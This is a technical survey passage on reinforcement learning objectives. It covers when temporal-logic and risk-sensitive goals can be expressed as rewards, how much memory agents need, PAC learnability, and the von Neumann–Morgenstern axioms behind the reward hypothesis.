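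The designer may also change the environment, for example by adding random exits as Hahn and colleagues do. Alur and colleagues consider changes that use at most one step of the original environment for each step of the new one and that don't depend on the transition probabilities. They prove that no such change turns "always stay safe" into a discounted reward for which nearly optimal policies are always nearly optimal for safety too. A tiny change in a probability can make a large difference to safety while barely changing the discounted value. For example, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step eventually fails if it is repeated forever, but its discounted value is almost the same as that of a perfectly safe action.

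### Paying by the long-run average

The designer can instead use the long-run average reward per step, which gives the distant future its full weight. To express "reach the goal", a reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent has reached the goal. The average is then 1 for successful runs and 0 for the others, so a policy's value is its probability of success. Alur and colleagues use this construction for reaching goals and a similar one for safety. However, they prove that this approach can't extend to "visit b again and again" if the machine's only input is whether b is true at each step, since the average then depends on how often b is true. They left open whether a machine that also takes the environment's states and the agent's actions as input could work.

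Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that an automaton can turn every ω-regular objective into a reward. They first show that memory is necessary, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that never visits the station and one that visits it once both end up repeating the same action in the same state forever, so any Markov reward gives them the same average reward. A machine that records whether the car has visited never, once or more than once can give a reward of 1 at each step in its "once" state.

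For objectives such as "visit b again and again", the machine uses a pattern of behaviour that is certain to succeed, with one prescribed action for each state in it. It gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent follows the pattern and 0 once the agent departs from it. The reward no longer depends on how often b happens. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine must also record those the agent has seen, which can make it exponentially large.

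An optimal policy for this reward is optimal for the instruction, and a policy within ε of the highest average reward is within ε of the highest success probability. But the reward doesn't rank all policies correctly, because a policy that visits b forever in another pattern satisfies the instruction but may earn an average of 0. The translation therefore succeeds only in the second of the first section's three senses, although its guarantee for nearly optimal policies goes beyond what that sense requires.

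### What an agent can learn from finite data

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from it in a known amount of time. The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, a PAC algorithm finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

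Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Stay up for 100 steps" is finitary, while "always stay up" and "eventually reach the goal" are not. The result covers every learning method, including those that never use a reward.

Their explanation uses two environments that differ in a single respect. The agent starts in a state with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with probability p per step and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other environment the actions are swapped. Until the agent has seen one of these transitions, it can only guess which action is right. To find a good policy with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

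N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough for all environments.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this problem, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

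This result does not apply to a discounted reward, because discounting makes the distant future unimportant, which changes the objective. Similarly, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes methods with a parameter such as ζ as optimising a substitute that matches the LTL objective only in a limit that the parameter never reaches.

### Guarantees that use more knowledge or more time

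The simplest way to get a PAC guarantee is to add a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 1,000 steps". This makes the objective finitary, but the agent also has to track how many steps have passed. A designer who wants to keep the original objective can instead supply some information about the environment.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a number T called the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, a run in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Under any memoryless deterministic policy, a run enters such a group and visits every state in it twice within T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε. T steps are therefore usually enough to show which states the run would keep revisiting forever.

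Their algorithm builds a model of the product from experience. Until it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it treats that action as certain to succeed, so the best policy in the model takes that action. The algorithm stops when its current policy can reach only well-tested actions within T steps. The policy is then within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples grows as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

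T is rarely known. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on it that uses only the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability, but this bound can be extremely loose. For 12 states, a smallest probability of 0.2 and ε = 0.05, it exceeds 20 billion steps. In one of their test problems, a small grid whose product also had 12 states, the true value for the same ε was 19. Even with that value, their formula gives about 71 million trials of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes and found an optimal policy in every observed run. Perez and colleagues suspect that far fewer trials would be enough.

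Other methods don't need such knowledge, but they don't guarantee success within a fixed number of samples. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy as the discount factor approaches 1. They prove that from some point on, all the resulting policies are optimal for the long-run average, and therefore for the LTL objective. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) instead guarantees that the agent's average loss per episode, compared with an optimal policy, shrinks towards zero. The agent may still use a non-optimal policy infinitely often, as long as it does so less and less frequently.

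The most recent method, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), avoids rewards altogether. Its agent guesses the smallest transition probability. At stage k the guess is 1/2ᵏ, and the agent collects enough data to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, provided that the guess doesn't exceed the true value. Once 1/2ᵏ is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy that close to the best must be optimal. If the smallest probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.1, both conditions hold from stage 10 onwards. The failure probabilities of the later stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many of them fail, and every stage after some point gives an optimal policy. The agent can't tell when it has reached that point, because it doesn't know the gap or the smallest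 probability.

Their method is for reaching a goal, but the other instructions in this section reduce to that problem. For an ω-regular objective, the goal is to enter the set of product states from which the agent can succeed with certainty. For an instruction about finite runs without a deadline, the goal is to reach an accepting state of the automaton, so the discounting problem also applies if the agent decides when to stop.

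A designer can also keep the infinite instruction out of the reward and use it as a requirement. In *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), the agent makes promises about its future behaviour, and any policy that might break a promise ranks below all policies that keep theirs. Discounted reward ranks only the policies that keep their promises. For example, a robot has to keep visiting a clean and a dirty laboratory, and loses reward for decontamination on the way back. A short cut saves time but carries a small risk of permanently disabling the robot. The robot would take the short cut if it followed only the reward. If it had only the promise to keep and the decontamination penalty remained, it would have a reason to keep postponing its next round.

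## Which objectives need unlimited memory?

The automata in the previous section have a fixed number of states, but some tasks need more. To check that an agent delivers exactly as many items as it collected, the reward has to depend on a count that can grow without limit. Other objectives are easy to check, but the agent needs unlimited memory to achieve the best result, for example when it must keep returning to one place forever while earning as much as possible at another.

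### Why a finite automaton can't check the delivery task

No automaton with a finite number of states can check the task. If an automaton has k states, there are more states needed than it has to distinguish k + 1 runs that begin by collecting 0, 1, 2, …, k items. At least two of these runs, with i and j items, therefore leave it in the same state. If the agent then delivers i items in both runs and stops, the automaton ends in the same state both times. It accepts both runs or neither, although only the run that collected i items has the right number of deliveries.

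Giving rewards along the way doesn't help. Without discounting, the run with i items would need the higher return if the agent then delivers i, and the run with j items would need it if the agent then delivers j. But in each case both runs earn identical rewards from that point on, so whichever run was ahead stays ahead.

The proof relies on a count that can grow without limit. If the agent can carry at most 20 items, 21 states are enough to record how many it still holds. Limiting the length of runs also bounds the count, and discounting makes a bounded count approximately enough. If γ = 0.99 and each reward is between −1 and 1, the rewards after step 1,000 change the discounted return by at most 0.0043. A counter that changes by at most 1 per step can therefore be capped at 1,000 with almost no effect on any policy's value.

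### Counters and stacks

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds one or more counters to a finite automaton. Each counter holds a non-negative whole number. The automaton works like a reward machine, except that its rules can also depend on whether each counter is zero. Each transition adds a fixed amount to each counter or subtracts 1 from it. In the delivery task, every collection adds 1 and every delivery subtracts 1. The agent fails if it makes a delivery when the counter is at zero, and it gets a reward if it finishes with the counter at zero.

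*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) introduces pushdown reward machines, which instead have a stack, an ordered list that the machine can read and change only at the top. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and then retrace its exact path back. The machine puts each outward move on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the move on top, which the machine then removes. A single counter can't check this task because it holds the number of moves but not their order.

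Even a single stack is not enough for some objectives. In an office task from Bester and colleagues, an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and then delivers everything. Comparing the coffees with the mail empties the stack, so nothing is left to compare with the deliveries, but two counters are enough for the whole task.

| Memory | Contents | A task it can check | A task it can't check |
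|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | one of a fixed number of stages | bring coffee after a request | deliver as many items as were collected |
| One counter | a whole number | deliver as many items as were collected | retrace a path |
| One stack | an ordered list | retrace a path | match mail, coffees and deliveries |
| Two or more counters | several whole numbers | anything a computer program can check | only what no program can check |

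The last row follows from the classic result that two counters can simulate any computer program. But the simulation can be extremely slow, and the counters' values can become enormous.

### The agent may need less memory than the reward

In principle, the augmented state has to include the full contents of the counters or the stack. After 20 moves in four possible directions, the maze stack can hold any of 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Varricchione and colleagues show that for tasks of this kind, the number of possible counter values must also grow exponentially with the length of the run, because any two different paths must leave different records.

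To retrace its path, the agent needs only the top symbol of the stack, which identifies the next move to undo. Varricchione and colleagues therefore train some agents that see only the top k symbols, while the full stack still determines the reward.

An agent that sees only part of the stack can miss information that matters. In one test, the machine puts one to five symbols on the stack, each standing for a paint stain, and the agent must order one unit of soap per stain. It is penalized for ordering too much. Only the agent that could see all five symbols learned to order the right amount every time.

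They also give a condition under which the top k symbols are enough. The designer first solves the problem with the full stack, up to some maximum size. If all states that differ only below the top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions, the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest. This check requires solving the large problem that the designer wanted to avoid. It's also stricter than necessary. In the maze, a longer stack means a longer way home and so a lower discounted value, even when the best next move is the same.

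The experiments show how much a smaller memory can help. In mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned the treasure task every time, while the agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze. An agent with counters, which stored its path as a number in base 4, also succeeded only there. The comparison puts counters at a disadvantage because the automaton could only add constants, so it needed exponentially many additions to record a move, and the time limit probably ended episodes early.

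Counters did better on a task that involves only counting, in which an agent visits A until B appears and then visits C as many times as it visited A. The best counter agent did about as well as the one that saw the top of a stack, though its results varied more. It used a learning method from Bester and colleagues. After every move, this method also works out what the reward and next counter value would have been for every other possible counter value, and it learns from all these cases.

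Bester and colleagues compared the counting automaton with finite reward machines on a similar task. No finite machine covers every possible count, so they trained a separate policy for each count, each with its own machine. The counting automaton needed only one policy and learned from fewer steps. However, if runs have a maximum length, a finite machine with one state for every counter value would give the same augmented MDP. The counter shortens the designer's description but doesn't reduce the number of states the agent must learn about. In the office task, for example, the counting automaton has three working states however much mail there is, while the finite machine needs more states as the amount of mail increases.

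A stack can also help agents with neural networks. In a task with moving balls, the agent touched eight numbered balls and then had to go through the numbers in reverse order, responding to whether each was odd or even. On the larger of two maps, only the agent that saw the top of the stack learned the task, while an agent whose recurrent network had to form its own memory did not.

### A best policy that needs infinite memory

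Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays at A. Moving to B and moving back each take one step and give no reward. The agent must visit B infinitely often and should maximise its long-run average reward. Defining this objective requires no memory, since both the reward and the visits to B depend only on the latest step.

If the agent stays at A for n paid steps between visits, each cycle has n + 2 steps and the average reward is

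n/(n + 2).

The average is 0.8 for n = 8, 0.98 for n = 98 and 0.998 for n = 998. It approaches 1 but never reaches it.

No other policy with finite memory reaches 1, even if it randomises. The agent's location and memory value together form a process with finitely many states. A run that keeps returning to B ends up in a group of these states that includes one where the agent is at B, and it spends a positive share of its steps in each state of the group. The unrewarded trips therefore keep the average below 1.

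An agent with unlimited memory can stay for one paid step in the first cycle, two in the second, and so on. After k cycles it has earned k(k + 1)/2 and spent 2k steps on unpaid trips, so its average is

(k + 1)/(k + 5),

which tends to 1. The agent still visits B infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It has to keep track of a number that grows forever.

Finite memory is enough for a designer who accepts a small loss. For example, an average of 0.99 requires n = 198. An agent that randomises doesn't need to count, and if it leaves A with probability 0.01 at each step, it averages 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98.

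But the designer has to choose how large a loss to accept, because no policy with finite memory is best and a larger n always gives a better one. As n grows, the policies also get closer to staying at A forever, which has an average of exactly 1 but violates the requirement to visit B.

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) has a similar example in which infinite memory raises the probability of meeting the target from 0 to 1. An agent earns one kind of reward in one place and another kind in a second place, and each switch takes a step that earns no reward. The target is a long-run average of at least 0.5 of each kind. Any policy with finite memory meets this target with probability 0, because it either switches for a positive share of the time or eventually stays in one place. An agent with infinite memory can meet the target by making each stay one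 step longer than the last. (Doubling each stay would fail, because the averages would keep swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔.) If the target is 0.49 of each kind, a policy with finite memory can meet it with stays of 49 steps.

Similar objectives can differ in how much memory they need. Dantam and Mayr (2024), in *Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs*, study an agent that must never run out of energy and must earn a long-run average payoff above zero. If it can do both with probability 1, it can do so with finite memory, though that memory may have to be exponentially large. If a parity condition, a general form of conditions such as "visit B infinitely often", replaces the payoff requirement, the agent needs infinite memory in some environments.

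### When can a running total stop?

The stock from earlier sections is also an unbounded counter, but in some problems the agent can stop updating it once it reaches a certain level. Suppose a miner keeps her gold only if she gets out of the mine. Each round, she can leave or dig. Digging adds 10 units with probability 0.9 and traps her forever with probability 0.1. If she has w units, leaving gives her w, while digging once more and then leaving gives her 0.9(w + 10) on average. Digging is better only if w is below 90. Her total never falls while she can still leave, so she can stop counting at 90.

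Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, call such a number a saturation point. Once the total exceeds it, the best action depends only on the state. Other researchers had already found saturation points for objectives like the miner's, where runs that never reach the goal count as 0. Piribauer and Baier found one for CVaR when runs end at a goal, rewards are non-negative whole numbers and there is no discounting.

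Suppose that every run has at least a 50% chance of ending within any ten steps, whatever the agent does, and that no step gives a reward above 3. At most half the runs can then collect more than 30 in total. If the designer cares about the worst 5% of runs, a run that has already collected 30 can't be one of them. Nothing the agent does after that affects CVaR, so the designer can cap the stock at 30.

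If the numbers are costs, the worst runs are those with the highest totals. The chance that a run lasts more than 50 steps is at most (½)⁵, or about 3%, so a run whose cost exceeds 150 is among the worst 5%. From then on, each further unit of cost lowers the agent's score by the same amount. The agent should therefore minimise its expected remaining cost, and it can do that without remembering the total so far.

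In both cases the agent faces a finite MDP. Piribauer and Baier prove that their algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the numbers in the problem, which can be exponential in their number of digits. Some objectives remain difficult even with a cut-off. For the miner's kind of objective, deciding whether any policy exceeds a given value is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. This is true even if rewards are non-negative and no run can visit a state twice.

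### Rewards of both signs

If some rewards are negative, a total can pass 90 and later fall below it, so the agent can't stop counting at 90. Piribauer and Baier connect this difficulty to an old open problem about sequences of numbers.

A linear recurrence sequence starts with k given numbers, and a fixed formula produces each later term from the k terms before it:

uₙ₊ₖ = α₁uₙ₊ₖ₋₁ + … + αₖuₙ.

The Fibonacci numbers are an example of a linear recurrence sequence, with uₙ₊₂ = uₙ₊₁ + uₙ. The Skolem problem is to decide, for any linear recurrence sequence of rational numbers, whether some term is zero. The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term is at least zero. Calculating the terms one by one will eventually reveal a zero if there is one, but if there isn't, the calculation never ends. An algorithm for the Positivity problem would also solve the Skolem problem, because once the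 terms are rescaled to integers, the sequence has no zero exactly when uₙ² − 1 is never negative, and the numbers uₙ² − 1 also form a linear recurrence sequence.

*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, nobody knew whether a general algorithm exists for either problem. There are algorithms for the Skolem problem when k is at most 4 and for the Positivity problem when k is at most 5.

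Piribauer and Baier build an environment in which the agent, like the miner, keeps its total only if it reaches a goal. The agent arrives with a positive total w and must choose between two states, s and t. Let d(w) be the value of t minus the value of s when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

From t, the agent returns to t with probability α₁ and loses 1, returns to t with probability α₂ and loses 2, and so on. Otherwise it reaches the goal. State s works in the same way, but leads back to s. If a coefficient is negative, the agent switches between s and t instead, with a probability equal to the coefficient's absolute value. (A rescaling that preserves every term's sign makes the coefficients small enough to serve as probabilities.) Reaching the goal is worth the same from both states, so it cancels out of the difference:

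d(w) = α₁d(w − 1) + … + αₖd(w − k).

This is the formula for the sequence. Another part of the environment sets the first k values. The agent should therefore choose t at a given total if the corresponding term is positive and s if it is negative.

For example, the recurrence uₙ₊₂ = 1.2uₙ₊₁ − uₙ with first terms 1 and 0.6 gives the cosines of multiples of about 53.13 degrees, whose signs never settle into a repeating pattern. In the resulting environment, the best choice is s for totals from 1 to 4, t from 5 to 7, s from 8 to 10 and t from 11 to 14. The choice never stops changing, so there is no saturation point, and the best policy needs infinite memory.

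Piribauer and Baier calculate the value, θ, of the policy that always chooses t. Some other policy exceeds θ exactly when the sequence has a negative term. An algorithm that could always decide whether some policy exceeds a given value would therefore solve the Positivity problem, and with it the Skolem problem.

They prove the same for CVaR. In their construction, two thirds of all runs go straight to the goal with a total of 0, whatever the agent does, so with τ = ½ the best target is always 0. The difficulty therefore comes from the inner problem, where the target is already fixed, and not from the search for a target.

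The same difficulty can arise without numerical rewards, when the question is whether some policy is certain to make a temporal formula true at more than a given share of steps. There is a saturation point and an algorithm for the formula "a until b", but for a slightly longer formula the question is at least as hard as the Positivity problem.

These results concern exact answers. Piribauer and Baier note that algorithms can approximate the best value for the miner's kind of objective, even when some rewards are positive and others negative. A later paper, *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023), adds that the value of a fixed policy without memory is easy to calculate for this objective, so the difficulty comes from choosing the best policy. The paper leaves open whether any algorithm can solve the exact problems.

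### Environments with infinitely many states

An environment with an unbounded counter or stack in its state has infinitely many states, one for each possible content, which can change how much additional memory the agent needs. For example, an agent in a finite MDP needs no memory to maximise its chance of visiting B infinitely often, but it might need memory if the MDP has infinitely many states or actions.

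Suppose that in each round the agent picks a whole number i, then either fails permanently, with probability 2⁻ⁱ, or visits B. An agent without memory faces the same risk in every round, so it is certain to fail eventually. Any agent with finite memory is also certain to fail eventually. An agent that knows the round number t can pick i = t + 5, which limits its total risk of failure to at most 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, or about 3%.

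Here a step counter is enough. In 1979 T. P. Hill asked whether an agent that knows only the state and the number of steps so far can always get as close as it likes to the best possible chance of visiting B infinitely often. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, constructed an environment in which it can't. They also proved that adding one bit of memory to the step counter is always enough.

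*Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (2022) studies objectives that depend on the rewards in an infinite run, such as a long-run average reward of at least zero. Some require no memory, while others require a step counter, a counter for the accumulated reward, or both. If the rewards are real numbers, the reward counter has to hold real numbers too. A designer who has added a reward counter to the state to define the task may therefore still need to give the agent a step counter.

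## Which objectives can no memory turn into a reward?

Some objectives can't be turned into rewards, even if the agent records its entire history and the designer can attach any reward to any history. This is because a policy's value is an average over runs, while the agent's memory covers only the current run.

### Expected return is linear in the trajectory distribution

Suppose that every run ends by a fixed step and that there are finitely many possible runs. A policy π gives each run ξ a probability P_π(ξ). Whatever the memory and the reward rule, the rewards along ξ add up to some number F(ξ), so the value of the policy is

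J(π) = Σ P_π(ξ) F(ξ).

More memory gives the designer more choice over F, and with the full history F can be any function of the run. But J is always a weighted sum of fixed numbers, with the probabilities of the runs as weights. In other words, J is linear in the trajectory distribution. (If the memory updates are random, the memory values count as part of the run.)

Now suppose an agent flips a coin at the start, then follows π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise. Each run has the probability pP₁(ξ) + (1 − p)P₂(ξ), so

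J(coin flip) = pJ(π₁) + (1 − p)J(π₂).

An agent that remembers its full history can produce the same trajectory distribution without storing the result of the coin flip. After each history, it takes each action with the same probability as the coin-flipping agent.

### A test with a coin flip

By this equation, the value of a coin flip between two policies always lies between their values. If the two policies have the same value, so does the coin flip. So if an objective ranks the coin flip above both policies or below both, no reward can express the objective's ranking, whatever the memory. This includes any objective that ranks two policies equally but ranks a coin flip between them differently.

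All six objectives in this table fail the test.

| Objective | First policy | Second policy | Fair coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the smaller of two average rewards | always left: 0 | always right: 0 | ½ |
| Maximise reward with an average cost of at most ½ | always work: breaks the limit | always rest: 0 | ½ |
| Minimise variance | return 0: 0 | return 10: 0 | 25 |
| Maximise CVaR with τ = ½ | return 4: 4 | return 0 (¼) or 8 (¾): 4 | 3 |
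| Maximise the entropy of the occupancy, in bits | always left: 0 | always right: 0 | 1 |
| Minimise the distance to a target distribution | return 0: ½ | return 1: ½ | 0 |

In the first row, the agent acts once, and left and right each give one unit of a different reward. The second row is the earlier example of work and rest. For CVaR, the worst half of the coin flip's runs return 0 (an eighth of all runs) or 4 (three eighths), for an average of 3.

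Entropy measures how evenly the agent divides its time, and designers maximise it when they want the agent to explore. In the last row, the distance is how far the returns have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The target, a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability, is an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues. They point out that if the target is a single number c, the distance becomes the average of |G − c|, which is an expected utility, so it causes no difficulty.

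### The axioms behind the test

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising an average. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their theorem to agents by treating histories as the outcomes of the gambles. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
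- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

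Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility u, so that the preferred gamble always has the higher average utility. The utility is unique except for rescaling and shifting.

The coin-flip test is a special case of independence. If A and B are equally good, independence requires a mixture of A and B to be as good as a mixture of B with itself, which is just B. Under CVaR, mixing can even reverse a preference. With τ = ½, a sure return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, and a fair gamble on −1 or 2 has a CVaR of −1. If each is mixed equally with a sure return of 2, the CVaRs become 0 and ½, so the option with the gamble is now preferred. Ávila Pires and colleagues use these gambles to show that CVaR violates independence.

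The theorem also gives a converse to the test. Given a utility u on histories, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as

r = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards telescope, so their sum over a run is the utility of the whole run (if the empty history has a utility of 0). For runs of bounded length, a reward with memory can therefore express a ranking of trajectory distributions exactly when the ranking satisfies the four axioms. This is also true if the designer ranks only the distributions that policies can produce in one finite environment, because a policy can also produce any mixture of two such distributions.

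### What memory removes

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which determines whether the reward can be Markov. It requires that if someone prefers one future to another, putting the same step in front of both multiplies the strength of that preference by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. This factor becomes the discount. The earlier objective of choosing different actions in two successive states violates only this axiom, which is why one bit of memory was enough.

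Memory makes the fifth axiom unnecessary, but not the other four. Bowling and colleagues blur this distinction in an example with a variance penalty. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent without memory can't do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute this limitation to the fifth axiom and conclude that a larger state overcomes it.

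The larger state makes the best policy available, but the ranking of policies also violates independence, so no reward with memory can reproduce it. Suppose the penalty is twice the variance. Choosing the opposite scores 1, and always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 2 × 0.25, which is also 1. A fair coin flip between these policies has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so it scores 0.875.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for all goals that satisfy the axioms and no others. A goal that violates the axioms may still be reasonable. For example, a company with many delivery vans might sensibly limit their average emissions, even though this limit violates independence.

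### What endless runs add

If runs never end, the designer has to decide how to compare them. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if, from some step onwards, the designer always prefers its distribution over the histories so far. This rule covers discounted, total and average rewards, but it can leave some pairs of policies unranked. For example, it ranks neither policy higher if one's expected total reward alternates between 1 and 0 while the other's stays at ½.

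Discounting adds a stricter condition. If the rewards are bounded and γ < 1, the rewards after step n can change the return by at most a constant times γⁿ, so events after step n must also change F by at most a constant times γⁿ. This condition is also sufficient. Let u(h) be the lowest value of F among all runs that begin with h. The designer can set the reward at each step t to the increase in u at that step, divided by γᵗ. These rewards are bounded, and their discounted sum is F minus a constant.

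"Visit b infinitely often" does not meet the condition, because no finite history shows whether the run will succeed. The probability of success is linear in the trajectory distribution, so the objective passes the coin-flip test, but success isn't a discounted sum of bounded rewards. Subramani and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of policies. A small change to a policy changes its value only slightly under any reward machine with discounting, but can make the value jump under a temporal formula or a long-run average.

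### Why strict priorities fail differently

A lexicographic objective has strict priorities. For example, it might compare policies by average safety and use average speed only to break ties. This objective passes the coin-flip test because two policies that rank equally have the same average safety and speed, and so does any coin flip between them. It also satisfies independence, but it violates continuity.

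Suppose an objective ranks policies by safety and uses speed only to break ties. Policy A has a safety of 1 and a speed of 1, B has a safety of 1 and a speed of 0, and C has 0 for both, so A ranks above B and B ranks above C. A coin flip that picks A with probability p and C otherwise has a safety of p. It is worse than B for every p below 1 and better than B at p = 1, so it is never as good as B without being better. But under any reward that ranks the three policies this way, the coin flip's value rises steadily from J(C) to J(A) as p increases, so it must equal J(B) at some p between 0 and 1.

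If safety and speed can each vary over a range, no numerical score can reproduce the ranking. Each level of safety would need its own interval of scores to separate fast policies from slow ones. There are uncountably many levels, but only countably many intervals fit on the number line without overlapping. As Bowling and colleagues note, Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions.

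A large weight on safety can still make the right policy optimal. Suppose there are finitely many deterministic policies, the safest ones beat all the others by at least 0.01 in average safety, and average speeds differ by at most 10. If the reward is the speed reward plus 1,001 times the safety reward, an optimal deterministic policy is the fastest of the safest ones. But this reward still ranks some stochastic policies wrongly.

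### Combining several average rewards

Many of these objectives are criteria on averages, which combine the average returns J₁, …, J_k of several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as such an objective, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k.

Two policies with the same k averages rank equally under the objective, so they must have the same value J under the new reward. J is therefore a function of the k averages. J and the averages are all linear in the policy's trajectory distribution, so J must be a weighted sum of the averages, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

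The argument also applies to an augmented MDP. If a reward on the augmented states expresses a criterion on averages, a weighted sum of the original rewards also expresses it, without memory. Adding memory therefore cannot make any more criteria of this kind expressible, though it can give the agent better policies to choose from.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi showed that, under certain conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every possible distribution over them. Skalse and Abate had to prove their version separately because an environment can have infinitely many runs, and the policies in it can produce only some distributions over those runs.

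They use the theorem to show when particular objectives are expressible:

| Objective | When a Markov reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Maximise the smallest average | only if the same reward has the smallest average under every policy |
| Reach as many targets for the averages as possible | only if each target is met by all policies or by none |
| Maximise one average once another reaches a limit | only if the limit never matters or both rewards rank policies identically |
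| Maximise the averages in strict order of priority | only if no two rewards give genuinely different rankings |

Two rankings count as genuinely different here if neither is the reverse of the other and neither ranks all policies equally. The second row applies even to a single target, such as an average return of at least 5. The next section covers versions of such objectives that apply to each run separately.

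### A map of objectives

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determine whether the first can express every ranking that the second can. Several of the 17 are equivalent, and the classes that matter here are nested, each including the one before.

| What the ranking uses | Example | Can a reward with memory express it? |
|---|---|---|
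| The average of a function of the run | probability of passing a threshold | yes, if runs have bounded length |
| Any score for the trajectory distribution | entropy, CVaR | not in general |
| Any ordering of trajectory distributions | strict priorities | not in general |
| Any ordering of policies | behaviour in a state the agent never reaches | not in general |

A single Markov reward is enough to construct every objective in the first row if the designer can apply any function f to the return. This works because the reward can give every run a different return. For example, if two actions have rewards 0 and 1 and γ = ⅓, the return encodes the agent's choices as the digits of a number in base 3. The function f can then decode the choices and assign any score to the run. A stock can therefore hold the entire history in principle, but f may be so irregular that a tiny error in the stock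 changes the score completely.

Subramani and colleagues also prove that any score for the trajectory distribution is equivalent to some score for the occupancy. The equivalence requires one reward for each combination of state, action and next state, or 400 rewards for ten states and four actions. It also depends on their restriction to policies without memory. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions. An agent that flips a coin once and repeats the same action forever has the same occupancy as one that flips a coin at every step. The first agent's returns vary much more, so an objective that includes variance distinguishes the two agents, but a score for the occupancy does not.

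Skalse and Abate also study tasks that depend on what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", and prove that Markov rewards typically can't express these either.

### One number is enough memory for any objective about returns

An objective that isn't a reward can still have a best policy, and finding it may not require the full history. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) consider undiscounted runs of fixed length in which the reward depends only on the state and action. They prove that for every policy that uses the full history, there is a randomised policy that uses only the time step, the state and the reward accumulated so far, and produces the same distribution of returns.

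The new policy can copy the old one's average behaviour. In state s at step t with accumulated reward z, it takes each action as often as the old policy does, averaged over all the histories that lead there. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 and then 0 in half its runs, and 0 and then 1 in the others. The old policy takes a last action worth 1 in the first case and one worth 0 in the second. Both histories give z = 1, so the new policy takes each of these last actions with probability 1/2. The return is 2 or 1 with equal probability under both policies.

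The result covers every objective that depends only on the distribution of returns, including variance, CVaR and the distance to a target distribution. It doesn't cover the entropy of the occupancy, because that depends on the states the agent visits.

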